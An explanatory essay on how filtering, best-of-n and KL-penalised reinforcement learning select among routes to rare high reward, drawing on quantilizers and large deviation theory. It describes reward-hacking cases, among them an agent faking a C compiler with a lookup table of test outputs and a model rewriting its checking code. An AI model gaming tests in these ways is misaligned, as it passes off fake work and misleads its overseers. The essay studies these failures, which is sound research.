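# Does filtering a model for rare high reward select the likeliest route to that reward?

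## Base models, imperfect scores and three ways to select for reward

Developers of language models often generate many outputs for the same task, score each one automatically, and keep those that score well, either to choose an answer for a user or to build training data. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model step by step so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. A simple claim about all these methods is that, when high scores are rare, they select whichever high-scoring behavior the model was already most likely to produce, whether that is honest work or a trick that fools the scoring.

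The claim relies on viewing a language model as a probability distribution. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) ignore the token-by-token process and treat the model as one distribution over whole sequences, which is also convenient here. An output may be a single sentence or the full record of an agent's work on a computer, in which case the record's probability also depends on the computer's responses.

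Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "base model" for a next-token predictor that has just been trained on web text. For questions about selection, it is more useful to define the base model more broadly, as the model before the selection or reward training in question, even if its developers had already taught it to follow instructions.

### The score and the quality it stands for

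The score is the number used for selection. It may come from software tests, a program that checks mathematical answers, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on human choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. The quality of an output is how good it actually is by the standard the score is meant to approximate. The scoring error is the score minus the quality. Much of the literature calls the score the proxy reward and the quality the true or gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a "proxy gap" as quality minus score.

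Software tests are a clear example of an imperfect score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run a visible suite of tests, each checking one feature alone. A hidden suite tested the same features in combination, as a real user would use them, and added no requirements beyond the specification. The score is the visible pass rate, and the hidden pass rate stands for quality, though only approximately because the hidden suite is also finite.

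One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only recognised each test program and reproduced the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts ranked them by visible score, so it chose the table-based version.

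Most of the scoring error in these experiments came from code whose parts worked separately but not together. When asked for a database, agents often wrote separate code for each command. Each piece passed its own test, but the pieces failed when a single query combined them. One such database scored 100% on the visible test suite and 35% on the hidden one. Zhao and colleagues classed failures of this kind as much more common than deliberate exploits, which they classed as rare.

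The error is harder to notice in a learned reward model because no line of code contains it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some answers and compared the rewards. A sound reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and any correct answer above any wrong one. All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones, and their accuracy in ranking the correct answer above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

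The direction of such an error can be hard to guess. An older model in the same study favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

### Routes and exploits

Wang and colleagues trace these failures to compression, which means reducing a standard with many aspects to one number. Very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating an argument, can then receive the same score. It therefore helps to group high-scoring outputs into routes, where a route is a class of outputs that reach a high score by the same means. An exploit is a route that relies on a flaw in the scoring, and reward hacking means taking such a route.

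*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which the routes to reward are easy to tell apart. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and one with the code that checks the answer. It can pass the check honestly by finding a valid expression. It can also cheat by rewriting the checking code to approve everything, or by changing the target or the given numbers until a trivial expression fits. The score is 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise. The quality is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, which a computer can verify exactly and with little computation. Khalifa and colleagues count an output as reward hacking when its score is 1 and its quality is 0.

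This definition doesn't require an intention to cheat. A model that gets a high score from a reward model because its answer is long is using an exploit in the same sense as an agent that rewrites a test file. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers both and sorts exploits by where the flaw lies: in surface features such as length or flattery, in reasoning that the scorer never checks, in the judge's blind spots, or in the files and tools used for scoring.

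### Filtering, best-of-n and tilting

In filtering, the developer fixes a score threshold, then samples outputs from the base model and keeps those that reach it until there are enough. The pass rate is the share of samples kept. Filtering conditions the base model on a high score, so each failing output's probability becomes zero and each passing output's probability is divided by the pass rate.

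Khalifa and colleagues used this procedure to prepare training data. They collected about 16,000 attempts at their puzzle from OpenAI's model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200 outputs, were exploits, which the filter couldn't remove because it used only the score. The researchers noticed that o4-mini sometimes tampered with the check when it had failed to find a correct solution, so the exploit was a fallback for hard puzzles and wasn't spread evenly across all of them. High scores were common in this case, whereas the claim about the most likely route concerns filters that almost every output fails.

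Best-of-n has no fixed threshold. The developer draws n outputs independently from the base model, scores all of them, and returns the one with the highest score. With n equal to 1 this is just the base model, and a larger n raises the bar that the winner has to clear. The procedure leaves the model itself unchanged. According to Lambert, providers often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer. Developers who want a better model rather than a better answer can go one step further and train on the winners. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, and notes that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. (Statisticians, and Korbak and colleagues, use the same name for plain filtering.)

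Tilting reweights everything and discards nothing. It multiplies the base probability of each output by the exponential of a constant times its score, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

P(y) = B(y) · exp(c · s(y)) / Z

Here B(y) is the base probability of output y, s(y) is its score, c is the constant that sets the strength of selection, and Z is the total. Low-scoring outputs remain possible but become less likely relative to high-scoring ones. Applying the formula exactly to a language model is infeasible. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that choosing even one token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

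To compare the procedures, suppose that a base model fails a programming task 90% of the time, solves it 8% of the time, and edits the tests 2% of the time. A failure scores 0, while solving the task and editing the tests both score 1. Tilting uses a constant of 2.2, which multiplies the weight of each attempt that scores 1 by about nine.

| | Base model | Filtering | Best-of-10 | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
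| Fails | 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 50% |
| Solves the task | 8% | 80% | 52.1% | 40% |
| Edits the tests | 2% | 20% | 13.0% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | 0 | 2.30 | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Honest solutions outnumber edited tests four to one in every column because the two routes earn the same score. When one route can score higher than another, the procedures give different ratios.

### KL divergence and reinforcement learning

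The last row of the table measures how far each procedure has moved the distribution. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

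For the filtered model in the example, the sum is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.02). Both ratios equal 10, so the divergence from the base model is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. With filtering, this divergence is always minus the logarithm of the pass rate, which here is one in ten. The divergence in the other direction, of the base model from the filtered one, is infinite because the base model often produces failures, which have zero probability under the filtered model.

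KL divergence also explains why an operation that nobody can carry out exactly deserves so much attention. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average score − β · D(P‖B)

where P is the model in training, B is the base model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep reinforcement learning from human feedback from changing a model too much. Korbak and colleagues showed that the distribution that maximises this quantity is the base model tilted by the score, with a constant of 1/β.

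The proof takes a few lines. Write T for the tilted distribution and Z for its total. Substituting the formula for T into the definition of D(P‖T) and rearranging turns the quantity above into

β · ln Z − β · D(P‖T)

The first term does not depend on P. The second is never positive and is zero only when P equals T, so the tilted model is the unique optimum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a tilted model also has the highest average score among all models within a given KL divergence of the base model.

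A small β allows a strong tilt toward high reward. With no penalty at all, as Korbak and colleagues observe, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, and the relative probabilities the base model gave the other outputs no longer matter. This is the ideal end point of training, but actual training uses a finite number of steps and samples and may stop somewhere else.

### What is at issue

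In the made-up example, several routes lead to a rare high score, and selection clearly returns mostly the one that the base model was likeliest to take to that score. The fake compiler is less simple because the result depends on the threshold. A filter that required a program to pass half of the visible tests would have accepted both programs, and the balance between them would then have depended on how often the agent produced each kind. A filter that required 90% would have accepted only the table, however rarely the agent wrote one. Selection depends on the probability of both taking a route and reaching the threshold by it, and a route that is common at modest scores may be almost absent at extreme ones.

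The answer matters in practice because selected outputs often become training data. Lambert records that the developers of DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, used rejection sampling to build a training set of about 800,000 samples. If the claim holds, the base model's likeliest route to the reward threshold determines what such a procedure selects. A developer could then forecast the result by estimating how often the base model reaches the threshold by each route, and could improve it without changing the threshold by making honest work easier or exploits harder. If the claim fails, the same forecast could be badly wrong, and the developer would have to study the scoring errors or the training process instead.

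Recent work suggests that harder selection does not necessarily favour exploits. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a second model picked the most promising of several candidate actions at every turn of an agent's work. Reward hacking occurred in nine cases when the model chose from four candidates per turn, and in four cases when it chose from eight. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n by comparing the highest scores of correct answers with the highest scores of incorrect ones. Depending on how these scores compare, a larger n can steadily improve the results or begin to make them worse.

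## What "the likeliest route" means exactly

Bayes' rule turns the claim about the likeliest route into an exact statement about filtering. Suppose that every attempt by the base model belongs to one route, whether or not it succeeds, so that an honest program with a bug still counts as an honest attempt. Write B(R) for the base probability of taking route R, and a(R) for the pass rate within that route. A sample takes the route and passes with probability B(R) · a(R). Filtering discards everything that fails, so the route's share of the survivors is

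share(R) = B(R) · a(R) / q

where q is the overall pass rate, the sum of B(R) · a(R) over all routes. Dividing the share of one route by the share of another removes q:

share(R) / share(S) = [B(R) / B(S)] · [a(R) / a(S)]

The odds between two routes after filtering are therefore the odds before filtering times the ratio of their pass rates.

Suppose that on a hard programming task, 98% of samples are honest attempts, 0.5% are attempts to exploit the tests, and the remaining 1.5% are samples that never pass, such as empty files.

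| | Share of samples | Pass rate | Takes the route and passes | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 98% | 0.1% | 0.098% | 19.7% |
| Exploit attempts | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 80.3% |
| Other attempts | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Honest attempts outnumber exploit attempts by 196 to 1, but an exploit attempt is 800 times as likely to pass. Among attempts that pass, exploits therefore outnumber honest attempts by about four to one (800/196).

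If the honest pass rate rises to 10%, perhaps because the task is easier or the base model more capable, the exploit's pass rate is 8 times the honest one instead of 800 times, and its share of the survivors falls to about 4%. The base model still attempts the exploit as often as before, and those attempts succeed at the same rate. But a developer who wants 1,000 survivors now needs about 9,800 samples instead of 200,000, and so collects about 39 exploits instead of 800. The two routes would produce equal numbers of survivors at an honest pass rate of about 0.41%.

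"Likeliest route" must therefore mean the route with the largest product B(R) · a(R), which is the one with the lowest route cost. In the table, the exploit has a route cost of 5.5 nats and honest work has 6.9. The difference of 1.4 nats corresponds to odds of about four to one in favor of the exploit, since e^1.4 ≈ 4. The likeliest route can differ from the base model's most common behavior. Honest work makes up 98% of the samples here, and a developer who read 100 of them at random would more likely than not see no exploit attempt.

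*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that conditioning also preserves the relative odds of the individual outputs that pass the filter, because it divides all their probabilities by the same pass rate. So for a filter, the claim is close to a theorem, provided someone has defined the routes.

### The choice of routes

The likeliest route can depend on how the outputs are grouped. Suppose the exploit attempts in the table consist of ten distinct tricks, all equally common and equally successful. Each trick accounts for 8% of the survivors, while honest work accounts for 20%. Honest work is then the likeliest single route, even though 80% of survivors are exploits. But if honest work is also split into a dozen algorithms with equal shares, each accounts for less than 2%, so each trick is likelier than any of them. Grouping all the survivors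 into a single route called "getting a high score" gives that route a 100% share, but doesn't distinguish exploits from honest work.

Grouping routes differently can change which one counts as likeliest, but it doesn't change the underlying shares, because a combined route's share is always the sum of its parts' shares. Which grouping to use therefore depends on the decision. A developer who plans to train on the survivors needs the total share of exploits, while one who is repairing the tests needs each trick listed separately. Closing one of the ten flaws, so that those attempts fail, lowers the exploits' total share only from 80% to 79%.

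Dividing a route into more variants doesn't make it more likely. In a discussion of *Explained simply*, a post about choosing at random among high-scoring actions, one reader worried that a clever system could generate thousands of trivial variations of a dangerous action and so crowd out the other options. Another replied that the candidates are sampled from a learned distribution. The variants then share the action's probability. The worry would be justified if the system wrote its own list of options and picked from it uniformly.

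The single most probable passing output may not belong to the most probable class of passing outputs. Suppose that a model can pass a test by writing any of a million honest programs, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, or by writing one fixed line that makes the test script exit early, with a probability of one in ten thousand. The exploit is ten thousand times as probable as any particular honest program, but the honest programs have a combined probability of 1%, so they make up 99% of the outputs that pass.

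This situation is very common with language models because there are so many ways to write the same thing. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs. Even a simple event, such as a particular word appearing in the text, can happen at many positions and after many different beginnings. The probability of one such text is a lower bound on the event's probability, but usually a poor estimate of it.

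### Effort, mixed tasks and narrow wins

The likeliest route is the one a model is most likely to take and succeed with, which may not be the one that takes the fewest steps, tokens or seconds. In the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, rewriting the checking code required no arithmetic, yet o4-mini usually solved the puzzle instead. Habits from earlier training can make a laborious route probable and leave a shortcut almost untried. Effort can still affect a route's probability indirectly, for instance when a length limit cuts off long solutions and lowers their pass rate.

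When exploits are a fallback, as they sometimes were for o4-mini on the same puzzles, the likeliest route differs from task to task, and the result of filtering a collection of tasks depends on how the samples are collected. Suppose the two versions of the worked example are a hard task, with an honest pass rate of 0.1%, and an easy one, with 10%. If a developer draws the same number of samples for each task and pools the survivors, 7.5% of them are exploits, because nearly all the survivors come from the easy task. If the developer instead keeps sampling until each task has the same number of survivors, 42% are exploits, even though the model and the tests are the same. The formula is correct in both cases, but "the base distribution" has to include the mix of tasks, and requiring a fixed number of passes per task gives the hard ones much more weight.

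Finally, the likeliest route may be only slightly likelier than the others. If five routes have passing probabilities in the ratio 30 : 25 : 20 : 15 : 10, the first is the likeliest, but 70% of the survivors took another one. Making success rarer doesn't change these shares if it divides all five probabilities by the same number. Survivors concentrate on one route only if the gaps between the routes' log probabilities widen as the threshold rises, which needs a separate argument. If two routes' log probabilities differ by 0.1 nats, the odds between them are only about 1.1 to 1, however rare success has become.

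### How much selection can amplify a route

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula for the share gives a limit at once:

share(R) ≤ B(R) / q

A filter that keeps a fraction q of samples raises the probability of any route by a factor of at most 1/q. For example, keeping one sample in ten can make a route at most ten times as common. In the worked example q is 0.498%, so the limit is a factor of about 201. The exploit became 161 times as common, because a fifth of the exploit attempts failed.

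The limit gives no protection against a route as common as that exploit, because 201 times 0.5% is more than 100%. It does constrain much rarer behavior. If the base model takes some disastrous action in one sample per million, the same filter cannot raise that action's share above about 0.02%, even if the action gets the highest score.

Best-of-n has a limit of the same kind. The returned output can take route R only if at least one of the n draws took it, and the probability of that is at most n · B(R). No assumption about the scores enters the argument. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution, which also makes it clear when selection comes close to the limit. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns output y with probability

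F(y)^n − G(y)^n

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference F(y) − G(y) is the base probability of y. Factoring the expression gives that base probability times a sum of n terms, none of which exceeds 1. All the terms are close to 1 when y is a rare output near the very top of the ranking, and such an output does become almost n times as probable. An output in the middle of the ranking gains far less, and soon starts to lose.

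With n = 200, the limit would allow the exploit's probability in the worked example to rise from 0.5% to 100%. The actual probability is about 51%, partly because all 200 draws fail 37% of the time.

A formula common in the literature gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues used the exact distribution to prove that this is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. If a model has two equally probable outputs, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

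### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for safer AI agents on the 1/q limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's article on the idea, which appeared in 2016. An ordinary maximizer picks the action with the highest expected score, and if the score is imperfect, this may be an action that no sensible person would take. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. It is a filter, and the designer sets its threshold by choosing the pass rate q. In MIRI's example, a system meant to cure cancer might lower cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. If that strategy is very improbable under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

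The guarantee limits the expected harm that the score leaves out, provided that no action's harm is negative. Quantilizing makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10%, has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

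Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on these terms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem. In outline, the proof has an opponent choose where the hidden cost lies. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as probable as it was originally, the opponent can put all the cost on that action, and the guarantee fails. A safe rule must therefore keep every action's probability at or below that cap. Raising the best-scoring actions to the cap and dropping the others, as a quantilizer does, gives the highest average score within this limit.

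Carey's version of the guarantee fits the case of an imperfect score directly. If the score never understates quality, and overstates it by k on average under the base distribution, then after selection

average quality ≥ average score − k/q

In the worked example, suppose a pass scores 1 and a passing exploit has a quality of 0. The average error k is then 0.004, and k/q is 0.80. Every survivor scores 1, so the guaranteed average quality is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, which is exactly the share of honest work among the survivors. The guarantee is tight here because all of the scoring error lies among the survivors, but the quality it guarantees is low.

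A larger q gives more protection but less useful work. On the same task, a 0.1-quantilizer would return a passing exploit 4% of the time, an honest pass 1% of the time, and a failure the other 95% of the time, because only about 0.5% of the base model's attempts pass. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that the base model already does fairly well.

The guarantee also depends completely on the base distribution. A limit of ten times the base model's expected harm offers little protection if that harm is already serious, and the developers of a language model may not know how serious it is. MIRI's announcement acknowledges this dependence and adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Carey's analysis explains why. Suppose that half of the base distribution's actions have a large hidden benefit and half have an equally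 large hidden harm. The hidden effects average to zero, so the base distribution looks safe. If the harmful half happens to score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer keeps only that half. The 1/q limit on probabilities still holds, but the selection has removed the benefits that offset the harm. Carey proved that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. When the hidden harm has a known maximum, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

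Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which an agent could achieve by falling over. Another was the score in a pinball game, where a player could trap the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved higher quality than reinforcement learning on the flawed score. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments were small, and the agents only approximated the theorem's quantilizer because they learned from a limited number of recordings (3,835 for the hopping robot, so the top 1% contained about 38).

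A more fundamental objection, which matters for long plans, is that the 1/q limit applies to whatever unit the selection acts on. If an agent selects each step separately, the factors multiply, and after T steps the limit is (1/q)^T. For example, a plan might have ten steps with four equally probable options at each, and one particular sequence of options might do great harm even though each step looks ordinary. The base distribution produces that sequence about once in a million plans. Selecting among whole plans with q = 1/4 can raise this to at most four in a million. But if the harmful option scores slightly higher than the others at each step, selecting the top quarter step by step produces the harmful sequence every time. The same multiplication applies to best-of-n when an agent chooses among n candidate actions at every turn, a procedure that developers already use. With four candidates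 per turn and ten turns, the limit is a factor of about a million, compared with four when choosing among four whole plans.

MIRI's announcement mentions poor behavior in repeated games, which is a simple form of this problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. It replaces the unknown cost of a whole plan with an unknown penalty term in the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. This generalises the assumption that the costs of repeated games are independent of one another. The harmful sequence above violates that assumption because all of its harm comes from the combination of its steps.

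A commenter on *Explained simply* described a straightforward way to build a quantilizer: train a language model that seems safe, estimate the score at the chosen percentile by sampling, and reject everything below it. The commenter also suggested best-of-n as a simpler procedure that is almost as good. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, another writer called training a quantilizer an open problem. These views are compatible because rejection works when the developer can draw about 1/q samples for each answer kept, but it doesn't train a model to produce the filtered distribution directly.

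### Estimating the probability of a rare route

To forecast what a strict filter will select, a developer needs B(R) · a(R) for each important route, but these numbers may be far too small to measure by counting, a problem that *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes. If an event's probability is well below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no example of it, and the resulting estimate of zero is the same whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. An estimate with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, so a one-in-a-billion event requires about 100 billion samples.

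Importance sampling reduces the number. The developer draws samples from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, under which the event is common, and then corrects for the change:

estimated probability = average of [B(y) / Q(y)] · 1(y is in the event), for outputs y drawn from Q

The factor 1(…) equals 1 if the output belongs to the event and 0 otherwise. The average is correct in expectation as long as Q can produce every output in the event that the base model can. The ideal proposal is the base model filtered for the event. Each of its samples would have the same weight, equal to the event's probability under the base model, so one sample would be enough. Constructing this proposal normally requires already knowing that probability, so practical methods approximate it.

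*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds its importance-sampling proposals by adding a vector to a model's internal activations that pushes it toward harmful answers. The work was motivated by how much ordinary tests miss. Given 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. The importance-sampling estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a route's probability measured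 on one prompt may be quite wrong for a paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the proposal. They adjusted the model's weights to make the event more frequent and used a KL penalty to keep the new model close to the old one. The penalty matters because of the grouping problem, since training can easily find one way for the event to happen and then produce almost only that way. The samples then look consistent, but the estimate is far too low because it leaves out the other ways. The training signal must therefore reward the whole event, even if it also rewards some outputs outside it. When the event was a chosen token appearing with a probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training.

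When a route has recognisable intermediate stages, multilevel splitting is an alternative. It writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six stages, each passed by one sample in ten. At each stage, the method discards the samples below the current threshold, copies the rest, varies the copies at random, and then raises the threshold. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied it to the internal activations of small models. Searching over actual texts often found no examples of the rarest events and so gave an estimate of zero. Their method failed this way less often, but its estimates depend on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations.

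*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another gradual method. It samples with an increasingly strong bias toward the rare outputs and starts each round from the last text of the previous one, so the samples are no longer independent. Methods that alter a text piece by piece can miss routes that look nothing like the starting text. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

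All these methods need to find examples, which is sometimes impossible in practice. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an extreme case in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. ARC's researchers tried a similar idea on small language models, fitting a distribution to the activations of ordinary samples and extending it into the tail. For events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, this worked better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that the main method of this type tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events, because it treats parts of the activations as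 independent when they are only uncorrelated.

Most of these tests used events much simpler than a route through a programming task, such as whether a particular token appears. Precision is also a problem when two routes are close in probability. In the worked example, 10,000 samples would contain about 40 passing exploits and 10 honest passes, enough to show which route is likelier. If both were a hundred thousand times rarer, the exploit would still be four times as likely as the honest pass. But for events that rare, Yang and colleagues' method had a typical error margin of a factor of 16 with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, which is too wide to tell which route a filter would mostly select.

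## Why rare events tend to happen in one way

Survivors concentrate on one route only if the gaps between the routes' log probabilities widen as success becomes rarer. Large deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast the chances of unusual averages shrink as more terms are averaged, explains why these gaps often widen. When success takes many steps and each needs a little luck, every step lowers a route's log probability, so a small difference per step between two routes adds up to a large gap.

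Suppose that one route costs 0.10 nats per step and another costs 0.12.

| Steps | Probability of the cheaper route | Probability of the dearer route | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10^-5 | 6.1 × 10^-6 | 7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10^-44 | 7.7 × 10^-53 | 5 × 10^8 to 1 |

In every row, the less likely route's negative log-probability is 20% larger than the likelier route's. The odds between the two routes depend on the absolute gap, which is 0.2 nats after 10 steps and 20 nats after 1,000.

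*Sanov's Theorem*, a set of informal lecture notes, states the general rule. If several mutually exclusive events have probabilities of about e^(−N·I), each with its own rate I, and one of them has happened, then for large N it was very probably the one with the smallest I. Frank den Hollander's textbook *Large Deviations* (2000) expresses this in a well-known maxim that a large deviation happens in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways. The theorems behind the maxim identify that way even when there are too many to list.

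### Sanov's theorem

The basic result comes from Sanov (1957), in *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*. Take n independent draws from a distribution B over a finite set of outcomes, such as n rolls of a die, and record the share of draws that gave each outcome. For large n the shares are usually close to B. Sanov's theorem gives the probability that they fall instead in some set A of other distributions:

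Pr(shares fall in A) ≈ exp(−n · D*)

Here D* is the smallest KL divergence D(P‖B) of any distribution P in A. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides, divided by n, approach the same limit.

*Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszar, Cover and Choi, 1987) gives the conditions. The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution, and every outcome must be possible. The set A must also have enough room near its closest point to B for the shares of each outcome in an actual sample to land there. A requirement such as "the average is at least 4.5" meets this last condition.

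The proof is mostly counting. The probability of one exact pattern of shares is the number of orderings that produce it times the probability of each ordering. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, applies Stirling's approximation for factorials to this product and obtains e^(−n·D(P‖B)). The probability of A is the sum of these probabilities over all its patterns. *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types* notes in its version of the proof that m possible outcomes give fewer than (n+1)^m patterns. For 100 rolls of a die, there are about 6 × 10^77 sequences but only 97 million patterns. The number of patterns grows like a power of n while their probabilities shrink exponentially, so as n grows, the patterns in A closest to B come to account for almost the whole sum.

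Yu (2022) proves in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* that the formula is also a strict upper bound at every n for sets that are convex in a suitable sense. A set of distributions is convex if mixing any two of its members gives another member, as with the set of distributions whose average is at least 4.5.

### A die that averages 4.5

The standard example is a die whose rolls average 4.5 instead of the expected 3.5. *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, a course page, traces it to lectures that the physicist E. T. Jaynes gave in 1962. Suppose someone rolls a fair die many times and the average is at least 4.5. By Sanov's theorem, the shares of the six faces are then almost certainly near the distribution that has the smallest divergence from a fair die among those with an average of at least 4.5.

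That distribution describes a tilted die. Its probabilities are the fair ones multiplied by e^(0.371 × face) and then renormalised, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower one.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Tilted die | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The divergence of the tilted die from the fair one is 0.178 nats, which is about how much the log probability of the rare event falls with each additional roll. Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the observed shares converge to this kind of distribution when the condition fixes one or more averages. *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015), from Tel Aviv University, gives a smaller example. If a variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and many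 draws average at least 3/7, the shares approach 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

Other patterns also average 4.5, such as one where half the rolls are sixes and the other five faces share the rest equally. Its divergence from a fair die is 0.294 nats per roll, 0.116 more than the tilted die's. In 100 rolls, it is roughly 100,000 times less likely than the tilted pattern. The tilted pattern is more likely because it spreads the departure from fair odds across all the faces instead of concentrating it on sixes.

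With 100 rolls, Sanov's exponent gives a probability of at most 1.8 × 10^-8 for an average of at least 4.5. The actual probability is about 1.5 × 10^-9, or roughly one batch of 100 rolls in 660 million. Most batches that reach this average are close to the minimum total of 450. Their mean total is about 452, because every extra point makes a batch less likely.

None of this changes the die. If a batch of 100 fair rolls happens to average 4.5, the next roll is still a six with probability one in six. The tilted probabilities describe the rolls inside the selected batches. (Jaynes's question was different, since it concerned the next toss of a die that nobody had said was fair.)

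### From shares to individual draws

Sanov's theorem concerns the share of each outcome in a whole batch of draws. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) proved a conditional limit theorem for single draws in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*. If we roll a fair die with any number of faces n times and condition on the average being exactly some possible value, the distribution of the first roll approaches the tilted distribution with that average as n grows.

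Their proof explains why tilting appears. The tilted die changes the probability of a sequence by a factor that depends only on the sequence's total, so two sequences that both add up to 450 have the same relative odds under either die. This means that 100 fair rolls that total 450 have the same distribution as 100 tilted rolls that total 450. A total of 450 is typical for the tilted die, so learning that it occurred barely changes the probabilities for any one roll. The first roll therefore keeps roughly its tilted probabilities.

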